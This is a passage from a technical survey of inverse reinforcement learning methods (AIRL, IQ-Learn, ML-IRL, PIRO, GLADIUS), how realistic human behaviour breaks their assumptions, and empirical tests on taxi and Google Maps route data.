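| Hopper | 3632.8 | 13.5 | 3535.7 | 3424.5 | 3316.4 | 3362.0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12266.1 | 2251.4 | 1298.8 | 3825.5 | 11873.2 | 12587.4 |
| Small maze | 35.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
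| Medium maze | 26.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Large maze | 11.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Pen | 1062.5 | −593.9 | −8.7 | −751.9 | −251.2 | 254.0 |

PIRO scored highest on every task except Hopper, but it reached only about a third of the demonstrator's score on the medium maze and a quarter on the pen.

AIRL's low scores may be due more to the set-up than to the method. It did far worse than GAIL on Hopper and Walker, where an episode ends when the robot falls, and better than GAIL on Half-Cheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode. That pattern fits the way AIRL's reward formula favours ending episodes early, a bias that absorbing states can correct.

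Comparing PIRO with ML-IRL is more informative because the two methods have much in common. PIRO scored higher on all nine tasks, by 1% to 18% on the walking and running tasks and by much more on the others. However, PIRO can also make several policy and reward updates per round, so the limit on reward changes may not explain the whole difference.

These scores measure how well the trained policies behave, not how accurate the rewards are. There is less evidence about the rewards. PIRO closely recovered a known reward on a grid of 49 squares. It also learned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, and that reward still mostly worked, with some failures, after Chen and colleagues added wind.

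### GLADIUS: logs and one known reward

The fourth method takes its assumptions from econometrics. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, learn Q from logged states, actions and next states, without rollouts or a model of the dynamics. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, requires an anchor action a₀ with a known reward in every state, and minimises the sum of two losses:

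−E[log π_Q(a | s)] + E[(Q(s, a₀) − r(s, a₀) − γE[V(s′)])²]

The first loss is behavioural cloning, which determines the differences between the values of the actions in a state. The second is the squared *Bellman error* of the anchor action, which measures how far that action's value is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation. This loss determines the overall level of the values in the state.

In the trip with traffic, suppose the researcher knows the values of a clear and a jammed road, and that joining the motorway has an immediate reward of 0. Drivers join on about 52% of trips, so the first loss puts the value of joining 0.06 above that of the local road. The second loss sets the value of joining to the average value of what follows, −1.94. The local road's value is then −2.00, which is also its reward because the trip ends there. In general, an action's reward is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],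 as in IQ-Learn. GLADIUS fixes the level of Q with a known reward, whereas IQ-Learn uses a penalty.

The second loss has a problem because a logged trip shows only one outcome. Even with the correct values, the difference for joining the motorway is either +0.94 or −0.94, so its average square is 0.88 instead of zero. Kang explains that squaring turns the variance of the outcomes into a bias. Minimising the uncorrected loss would pull the values of a clear and a jammed road closer together.

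GLADIUS corrects this with a second function, trained to predict the average of V(s′) from the state and action. The squared error of its best prediction equals the variance, so the algorithm subtracts that error, multiplied by γ². Subtracting a minimum turns the problem back into a min–max problem, which GLADIUS solves by alternating gradient steps. But the second function is fitted by ordinary regression, with a single best answer for each Q. Fitting it requires no planning, and the algorithm does not have to keep updating a policy to match a changing reward.

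Kang and colleagues use the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* to prove that training converges to the true Q. The condition requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum, so training cannot stop at a false minimum. The optimisation error after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The statistical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

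However, a small Bellman error does not guarantee an accurate reward. Rawat and Rust point out that when γ is close to 1, values can be far off even with a small Bellman error. Suppose the anchor action keeps a driver within a district, and the fitted values miss the Bellman equation by 0.05 in every state there and are exact elsewhere. At γ = 0.99, the values inside the district are off by 5, and the inferred reward of a road leading into it is off by nearly as much. Yet the average squared Bellman error in the district is only 0.0025.

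Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated data from Rust's bus-engine problem and from a version with many more state variables. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods. In a simulation the anchor's reward is known exactly, so these tests do not show how the method performs when that reward is wrong.

### Guarantees and experiments

The table compares the methods with AIRL. None requires knowing the dynamics in advance, although some need an environment or simulator to run policies in.

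| Method | Fresh rollouts? | Known dynamics? | Reward recovered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Yes | No | State-only reward, correct up to a constant under strict conditions | Describes the saddle point, not whether training reaches it |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | No | Reward read off from Q, tied to the training dynamics | Single maximum |
| ML-IRL | Yes | No | Explicit reward, state-only or state–action | Reaches a stationary point, or the global maximum if the reward is linear |
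| Offline ML-IRL | No | No, estimates them from logs | Explicit reward that may offset the uncertainty penalty | As for ML-IRL, plus a bound on the error from the learned model |
| TRRO and PIRO | Yes | No | Explicit reward, state-only or state–action | TRRO never lowers the likelihood; none for PIRO |
| GLADIUS | No | No | Reward of every action, if the anchor rewards are right | Converges to the true Q |

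Several of these guarantees assume simpler settings than those in the experiments. IQ-Learn's proof assumes finitely many states and actions and allows Q to be any function, but most of its tests used neural networks, and many had continuous actions. With a neural network, J is still concave in Q but generally not in the network's weights. ML-IRL's global guarantee holds only for a linear reward, and even its weaker guarantee assumes exact soft values, which SAC only approximates. The offline version's sample bound depends on the number of states, so it does not apply to a robot with continuous joint angles. TRRO's guarantee assumes finitely many actions and an exactly optimal policy.

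GLADIUS matches its theory most closely in the bus-engine tests, which have few actions and no policy to train. For a neural network, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is still an assumption about that network and its data.

Dropping the discriminator removes one source of instability but not the lag between reward and policy. IQ-Learn and ML-IRL both need an approximate policy on the robot tasks, and Chen and colleagues say PIRO's stability still depends on a stable policy optimiser.

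## Where real human behaviour breaks the assumptions

Dropping the discriminator changes how a method fits the reward, but not what it assumes about the person. MaxEnt IRL, AIRL and their relatives all assume that the demonstrator

- has one reward that stays the same,
- knows the true dynamics,
- decides from a state that the observer also sees in full, and
- is *Boltzmann-rational*.

A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value and β controls how reliably the person picks the better action. MCE IRL uses the soft value for Q, and Bayesian IRL uses the ordinary value.

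People break all four assumptions. When they do so consistently, more data only makes the fit more confident in the wrong reward.

### One reward for everyone

Suppose half the drivers in a city like the motorway and half dislike it. Those who like it have θ = +2 and take it on 88% of trips, while the rest have θ = −2 and take it on 12%. Across the pooled data, drivers take the motorway on 50% of trips, so the fitted weight is θ = 0, which matches neither group.

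The pooled model gets the average right until something changes. If widening the motorway adds 1 to its reward, the model predicts that 73% of trips will use it, but the actual share rises to 95% in one group and 27% in the other, or 61% overall.

With one recorded trip per driver, nobody could detect the mixture, because indifferent drivers would also produce a 50% split. Two trips per driver are enough, because someone who has taken the motorway once takes it again 79% of the time in the mixed city, but only 50% of the time in a city of indifferent drivers.

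The simplest remedy is to fit separate weights for each person. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues say this is trivial with their method but warn that a model fitted to a few records of one person may generalise worse than one fitted to everyone's data. They hoped to supplement each person's data with data from people with similar characteristics.

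Another fix treats each driver's type as a *latent variable*, which the researcher infers instead of observing. With the two types above, one motorway trip raises the probability that a driver belongs to the first type from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. Fitting alternates between computing these probabilities and re-estimating each type's weights. The likelihood is no longer concave, so the fit can get stuck at a local maximum below the highest one.

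*InfoGAIL*, which Li, Song and Ermon introduced in 2017, adds a latent variable, called a code, to adversarial imitation. At the start of each rollout, the algorithm draws a random code, say 1 or 2, and gives it to the policy along with the state. A second network predicts the code from the policy's behaviour. The policy receives a bonus equal to the log of the probability that this network assigns to the correct code, which discourages the policy from ignoring the code. In a driving simulator, one code came to produce overtaking on the left and the other overtaking on the right.

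The bonus can also exaggerate the differences between people. If code 1 takes the motorway on 88% of trips and code 2 on 12%, the average bonus is −0.37. If code 1 always takes it and code 2 never does, the bonus rises to zero. Both policies use the motorway on half of all trips, so a discriminator that receives one choice at a time can't distinguish them. Training therefore favours the exaggerated version unless the entropy bonus is strong enough to prevent it. InfoGAIL is based on GAIL, so it recovers no usable reward. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) added a similar latent variable to AIRL to recover one.

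One person's preferences can also shift over time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a standard example. Most people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A fixed daily discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because the later payment is always worth 1.1γ times the earlier one. *Hyperbolic discounting* can produce it. For example, if a sum's value is divided by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days until payment, the $110 is worth $15.30 at first and the $100 is worth $14.30, but 30 days later they are worth $91.70 and $100.

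Someone who expects to be tempted may avoid the temptation, for instance by taking a longer route home that doesn't pass a bakery. A standard IRL method would infer that this person dislikes bakeries. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) instead inferred a person's preferences together with the form of their discounting of future rewards, which works if the model includes the person's bias.

### Wrong beliefs and hidden information

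A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Shah and colleagues use this example of the *planning fallacy* to illustrate behaviour that noisy rationality can't explain. The student may have wanted to finish early and underestimated the work. If the model has the correct dynamics, the explanation has to come from the reward, and IRL could infer that the student wanted to finish late.

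People's wrong beliefs can produce a large error in the fitted reward. Suppose a motorway has a reward of −1 when clear and −5 when jammed, each on half of all days, and the local road has a reward of −2. Drivers who wrongly believe that the motorway is clear on 90% of days value it at −1.4 and take it 65% of the time. A researcher who uses the correct odds values it at −3 and expects drivers to take it 27% of the time. To fit the data, the researcher has to add 1.6 to the motorway's reward, which treats the drivers' false belief as a preference for the motorway. If an app then tells everyone the true odds, the fitted model still predicts 65%, but the actual share drops to 27%.

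*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes the same problem in robotics, where a person unfamiliar with a robot arm's controls moves it badly and the robot infers the wrong goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed inferring a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks whose goal is known, then using those beliefs to interpret their behaviour in other tasks.

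Hidden information has a similar effect. Suppose the drivers know the true odds and also hear a traffic report before they leave, but the researcher has no traffic data. Drivers take the motorway on 73% of clear days and 5% of jammed days, or 39% overall. The researcher again expects 27%, and now infers a preference of 0.55 for the motorway. A traffic report tells drivers about what happens next, so it doesn't fit the private shocks in the econometric model that Rawat and Rust describe, which the standard model assumes carry no such information.

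The fix is to record more of what people know, though this only helps with information that researchers have collected. Ziebart and colleagues later added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to their model of Pittsburgh drivers.

The state may also leave out how long an activity has lasted. Ziebart and colleagues use the example of someone who brushes their teeth for about 90 seconds, give or take 15. If the state is only "brushing", the model assumes the same probability of stopping in every second. If the average is 90 seconds, the most likely duration is one second, and only 13% of sessions last between 75 and 105 seconds. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about 68% of sessions would fall in that range. *Semi-Markov* models represent durations explicitly, but Ziebart and colleagues listed combining them with efficient maximum entropy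 learning as an open challenge.

### Habits that look like preferences

Boltzmann rationality assumes that each choice is independent of earlier ones, given the state. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate why this is a problem with a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on day five, because earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

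Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Each observed action provides evidence about which policy the person follows. Suppose there are two routes, and always taking B is worth 1 more than always taking A. With Laidlaw and Dragan's setting for how decisive people tend to be, the predicted probability of route A rises from 33% on the first day to about 95% after four days of A.

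There are too many policies to list, so the method trains a neural network that receives a random vector along with the state. Each vector gives a different policy, much as each code does in InfoGAIL. A discriminator keeps the policies varied, so this fix also relies on adversarial training.

The test used records of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a behavioural clone trained on separate human data, although it could adapt to each player only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. It also produced better artificial teammates than the Boltzmann model, but those tests used a simulated human partner.

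In these experiments, the reward was known, which isn't the case in IRL. Habits are arguably more misleading when the reward is unknown. Suppose the commuter takes route A four days in a row, and either A is better by 2 or B is better by 2. If each day's choice is made independently, the four days favour A being better by e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. If the commuter picked a habit once and kept it, they favour A being better by only e², or about 7 to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but left testing this to future work.

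*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a smaller change, which is to let β vary between states. The model can then represent someone who chooses reliably at a familiar junction and erratically at a new one. However, we still can't separate the strength of a preference from the randomness of the choice by observing choices at a single junction, so the method needs a further assumption that links β across states.

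### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Each of these repairs assumes a particular kind of bias. It would be better to learn both the bias and the reward from behaviour, with no assumption about either, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible.

They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observed policy is π = p(R). They also assume the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so collecting more data can't help.

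The argument starts from the fact that the policy alone cannot rule out any reward. For any reward R, some planner outputs the observed policy π regardless of R.

The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

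- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Each absurd pair needs only a few lines of code beyond π. They argue that the realistic pair needs much more because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd pairs.

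This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments, and any measure of program length depends on the programming language. But their second argument doesn't require human biases to be complicated. For any pair (p, R), define a planner −p that responds to each reward as p would to its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy and is about as simple. A commuter who takes the motorway every day could like it and plan well, or hate it and consistently choose the route they like least.

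The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every environment, so a second environment doesn't help distinguish them, although it separated the doors from the rooms earlier.

MaxEnt IRL and AIRL avoid the problem by fixing the planner as soft-optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* because it must come from outside the data. They don't claim that all such assumptions are bad. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some normative assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance by their own standards, would rule out the perverse commuter.

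### How much a slightly wrong model matters

A researcher who assumes a particular planner will almost certainly get it slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. They used two standards of success: the weaker requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

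| Assumed model | Errors tolerated for the same optimal policies | Errors tolerated for the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann, with ordinary values | Any, if the most frequent action in each state is an optimal one and every action has some probability | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

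A Boltzmann-rational model therefore finds the right optimal policy even when its probabilities are wrong, as long as people choose the best action most often. The commuter who always takes the worse route violates that condition.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the dynamics or the discount factor γ. This is because shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged only if it uses the right γ. Suppose the demonstrator's γ is 0.99 and the researcher assumes 0.98. A shaping term that uses 0.98 doesn't affect the researcher's fit, but it differs from the correct shaping term by −0.01 × Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the learned reward includes a false penalty of 10 for entering that state.

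Even a small error in the discount factor γ can make the inferred reward substantially wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards that ignores scale and shaping. The distance runs from 0 for rewards that rank policies identically to 1 for opposite rewards. The paper proves that if the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards. The same holds for any error in the assumed dynamics.

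They also showed that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward almost opposite. This is easiest to see when people are close to indifferent. If the reward for one of two roads is 0.01 higher than for the other, drivers take it on 50.25% of trips, and if it is 0.01 lower, they take it on 49.75%. Distinguishing 50.25% from an even split at two standard errors would take about 160,000 trips.

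These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they sound. If drivers are indifferent, recommending the wrong road does them very little harm, but if they care and choose carelessly, it may do them a lot. A value of 1,000 for Φ is also odd in a city where other rewards are around 1, and a penalty on large rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may weaken their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward.

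*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* reaches more optimistic conclusions. Under additional assumptions, it bounds the error in the inferred reward, and the bound becomes simpler for biases such as short-sighted planning and false beliefs about the dynamics. Its experiments on grids and a simulated spacecraft landing also gave encouraging results. Skalse and Abate object that the bound relies on a technical condition whose plausibility nobody has checked, and that it assumes a single best-fitting reward. They also object to measuring the error by the numerical difference between rewards. By that measure, the rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 above are almost identical, although they make opposite roads optimal.

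Some biases can make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whatever the prizes near it are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the prizes from their behaviour. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer can infer which one they prefer. The observer has to know about the optimism to draw the right conclusion.

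### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that some assumptions are necessary, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also made one of two other assumptions. In the first version, the researcher knows the reward in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the second, the researcher knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The network therefore starts as a copy of an optimal planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

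The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents on small grids, some with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and half with added Boltzmann noise. For each method, the table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it optimized the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods use the same neural planner, and the last uses exact planning.

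| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known | Exact planner, assume optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

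Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. The second version scored only 2.6% without the optimal starting point, which shows how much it relies on the assumption that people are nearly optimal.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate neural planner. That holds for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. But the exact planner failed almost completely with several of the noisy demonstrators, and real people are noisy. The published results don't include an exact planner with a Boltzmann model, which would have been a more useful comparison.

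These demonstrators were all simulated, and each had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this consistency a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different situations.

### Rollouts among people who react

Wrong assumptions about people affect every method, but AIRL has further problems because it needs rollouts. One driver's choice of route hardly changes the traffic, so MaxEnt IRL can plan on a fixed map. When a driver merges onto a motorway, however, the drivers nearby respond, so simulated rollouts need a model of how they respond.

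Researchers often have only recordings of those drivers, and a recorded car can't respond to the policy being trained. Suppose a driver in the recording merged at second 5, at 25 metres per second, and the car behind braked from 30 to make room. The policy merges at second 3, at the same speed and 8 metres ahead of the same car. A real driver would brake at once, but the replayed car continues at 30 metres per second until second 5. That is long enough to close 10 metres, so it hits the policy's car. The demonstrations contain no such crashes, so the discriminator learns to give early merges very low scores. The recovered reward then includes a penalty for early merging that may not reflect any driver's preferences.

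Training therefore needs a *reactive simulator*, in which other road users respond to the policy. Building one requires models of those road users, usually learned from the same kind of recordings, which is another imitation problem. Any flaw in these models can also distort the discriminator's output. If the discriminator can identify simulated traffic from the other cars alone and outputs D = 0.1, AIRL's reward is −2.2 per step even for a policy that drives exactly like the demonstrators, which encourages the policy to end episodes early.

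Feature matching is less exposed to this problem because it compares only the features the researcher chose. Methods such as GLADIUS need no simulator during training, but forecasting what happens when many people change their behaviour still requires a model of how others respond.

Human demonstrations are usually few, which makes them easier for the discriminator to memorise. They also vary from person to person, and a discriminator that sees several trips by each driver can use that variation to tell human trips from the policy's. In the mixed city, drivers repeat their last choice 79% of the time, while a policy with no memory or latent code does so only 50% of the time, whatever its reward. More training can't remove that difference.

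### Every other person adds a learner

One way to make the other drivers react is to train a policy for each of them. But each policy is then part of the others' environment, so the dynamics change during training as well as the reward.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) extended AIRL to multiple interacting agents in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main assumption is that the demonstrators are in a noisy equilibrium, in which each person's choice is a softmax response to what everyone else does.

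For example, when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, each gains 2 by going if the other waits, and loses 2 by going if the other goes. In equilibrium, exactly one of them goes 88% of the time, both go 6% of the time and both wait 6% of the time. Each driver goes half the time, so a model of one driver that ignores the other would fit θ = 0, as if drivers were indifferent between going and waiting. The mixed city also gave θ = 0, but here the drivers all have the same strong preferences.

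Fitting the joint behaviour of many people is hard because the partition function has to cover every combination of their actions. Ten drivers with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations. Multi-agent AIRL instead models each person's action given everyone else's, so it has to cover only five options for each driver. It trains a separate policy and discriminator for each person.

The equilibrium assumption requires people to anticipate each other correctly, but drivers at a bridge sometimes misjudge whether the other will wait. The drivers also need something to coordinate on, such as who arrived first, because two independent policies that each go half the time would both go on 25% of occasions instead of 6%. Yu and colleagues tested their method on small simulated games, using trained policies as demonstrators, so the results don't show how well the assumption fits people.

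With a large enough crowd, a model can ignore individual interactions. In a *mean-field game*, each person responds only to the distribution of what everyone is doing, such as the share of traffic on each road. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn the problem back into one for a single person. The method holds the crowd at its observed distribution and solves the MCE IRL problem, with the extra condition that the distribution stays the same when everyone follows the policy. For linear rewards, this problem is convex, so gradient descent can solve it without an adversarial game.

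The method requires several strong assumptions. Everyone must share the same reward and policy, which excludes a city where people have different rewards. The crowd's distribution must stay constant, which excludes the build-up of a rush hour. The researcher must already know that distribution and the feature averages. Long-run averages must not depend on where a person starts. This may suit someone who commutes every day, but after a single trip the car stays parked, so the long-run average would describe only the parked car. Alkır and colleagues tested the method on simulated models of spreading malware and consumer choice, where the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'.

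Closely matching how people are distributed at one observed level of crowding doesn't show how they react when the crowding changes. Suppose half of all drivers use the motorway and the local road has a reward of −2. The motorway's reward could be −2 regardless of traffic, or −1 − 2μ, or −4μ, where μ is the share of drivers on it. All three equal −2 when μ is one half, so they fit the data equally well. If roadworks then lower the local road's reward to −3, the three rewards predict motorway shares of 73%, 66% and 62% respectively.

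## Comparisons of the two methods on human and simulated behaviour

A model can match how people behave today and still make the wrong forecast when conditions change. Any comparison of IRL methods therefore depends on what it measures, and studies measure three different things:

- how closely the model matches new behaviour under the same conditions;
- how close the inferred reward is to the demonstrator's true reward;
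- how well the model predicts behaviour after the conditions change.

In the earlier toll example, a model in which drivers value time and a model in which they don't both matched the observed 30% of trips that used the toll route. If roadworks cut the time saved by that route from ten minutes to five, the first model predicts that its share of trips will fall to 14%, while the second still predicts 30%.

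Tran and colleagues ask for different evidence to test predictions, rewards and forecasts. Trips held back from fitting can test predictions under current conditions. Testing the reward requires data from a simulation in which the researcher knows the true reward. Testing a forecast requires records from before and after a real change, without refitting the model in between.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

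Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt IRL on the taxi data they developed it for. They fitted each model to 20% of the cleaned trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The models had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and end.

The table shows how much of the real route's distance the prediction covered, the share of trips on which it covered at least 90%, and the average log-probability of the real route. The travel-time rule picks the fastest route given the speed of each road, without any learning.

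| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-time rule | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are significant at the 1% level. But most of its improvement over the travel-time rule came from learning the drivers' preferences, not from using MaxEnt in particular. MaxEnt's predictions matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance driven than the travel-time rule's did, and the best route under the action-based model's weights matched 5.4 points more than the travel-time rule.

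The maximum entropy distribution made more difference to the probabilities. A gap of 1.06 in log-probability means MaxEnt typically gave the real route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. This matters for applications that need more than a single best guess, such as predicting a driver's destination.

The test covers new trips but not new drivers or a new city. Tran and colleagues warn that random splits of trips can put the same traveller, destination and nearby roads in both the training and the test data. With only 25 drivers, a significance test that treats every trip as independent would also overstate the certainty of the result.

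Drivers prefer different routes for the same trip, so no model that ignores who is driving could have predicted every route. In the companion paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) surveyed 21 students who regularly drove in the city. For the trip they knew best, the students could choose among seven routes, and no route was the favourite of more than eight students at any time of day. Fifteen students changed their choice depending on conditions such as rush hour or snow.

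### Planning on Google's road network

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied IRL to a far larger road network than Pittsburgh's. It used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation, all from two weeks of Google Maps navigation. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments for individual roads. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published real-world application of IRL.

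Four changes made the planning affordable:

- The engineers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, so many machines could work in parallel.
- They compressed the map by merging any road with a single exit into the road it leads to, and by splitting junctions with many exits into smaller ones. This made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.
- They started the backward pass from the value of the best route from each road, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds quickly. The original algorithm starts with information only at the destination and needs many steps to spread it across the map. The better starting point made training 16% faster.
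- They limited how far ahead the model treats choices as random. *Receding horizon inverse planning* (RHIP) applies a softmax to the driver's first H choices and assumes that the driver takes the best route from there.

RHIP includes several earlier methods as special cases. With no limit on the horizon H it is MaxEnt IRL, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with H = 0 it is maximum margin planning. A horizon of ten gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider every route over the next few junctions and rely on a rough estimate for the rest of the trip. Even with the faster training, the final model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years to train.

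### What better routes meant at Google

The study reports that IRL improved route quality by 16–24% over a travel-time rule with penalties that engineers had set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Quality was measured by exact matches, so a predicted route that differed from the driver's by one street counted as wrong.

For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a relative increase of 16%. The overlap between predicted and real routes, which also counts partly correct predictions, rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, whose exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6% in the test cities. There were no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

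The next table shows the percentage of exact matches for cars in the nine test cities, by IRL method and type of reward model.

| Method | Weighted features | One parameter per road | Neural network | Network plus one parameter per road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
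| RHIP | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

For the three probabilistic methods, the reward model mattered much more than the choice of method. Giving MaxEnt a separate parameter for each road instead of weighted features added four percentage points, while the three methods differed by less than one point under any given reward model. RHIP beat the next-best method by about 0.2 points. Barnes and colleagues call this significant, but their threshold was p < 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

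A parameter for one road doesn't necessarily represent what drivers prefer. In Nottingham, Google's data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a higher reward for that road, which corrected the prediction by offsetting the error in the map.

With one parameter per road, MaxEnt matched more routes exactly than it did with weighted features, but its average log-probability for the real car route was lower, at −26.7 compared with −4.4. It was therefore far more confident when it was wrong. Adding the neural network raised the average to −2.9.

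The trips are also limited as evidence about preferences because they come from users of a navigation app, some of whom were presumably following its directions. Tran and colleagues point out that such routes reflect the platform's choices and not necessarily what the population prefers.

The comparison left out AIRL and GAIL. Barnes and colleagues avoided learned policies because these depend on the destination.

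### AIRL on taxi routes in Shanghai

In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang tested AIRL on 24,470 taxi trips in a part of Shanghai with 712 road segments. They excluded trips with fewer than 15 segments, since about 80% of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. The baselines were GAIL, behavioural cloning, the recursive logit and two models that choose among the five shortest paths.

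The recursive logit uses the same formula as MaxEnt IRL, so comparing it with AIRL is close to comparing MaxEnt IRL with AIRL on human data. AIRL did better on all four measures, including the similarity of individual routes and the log-probability of the real routes. It also consistently did better than GAIL, though not by a large margin.

The two methods differed in their inputs and in the flexibility of their rewards. AIRL used a neural network with features of the remaining trip, such as the length of the shortest path to the destination and the number of turns on it. The recursive logit used a weighted sum of road and turn features. Zhao and Liang note that its values already account for the remaining distance, but its reward could not represent complex combinations of features. Comparing AIRL with a neural MaxEnt model given the same inputs would have separated the effect of adversarial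 training from that of a more flexible reward.

AIRL needed the extra features. Zhao and Liang found that standard AIRL could get stuck in loops and never reach the destination, because AIRL has to find it by trial and error. MaxEnt avoids this problem because its backward pass starts at the destination.

These features also make the learned reward harder to interpret. The distance to the destination influenced it most, which Zhao and Liang take as evidence that drivers prefer shorter routes. But that distance is also a good estimate of the value of the rest of the trip. Because the reward could depend on the action, AIRL was not guaranteed to separate drivers' preferences from this value, as in the earlier example with two doors.

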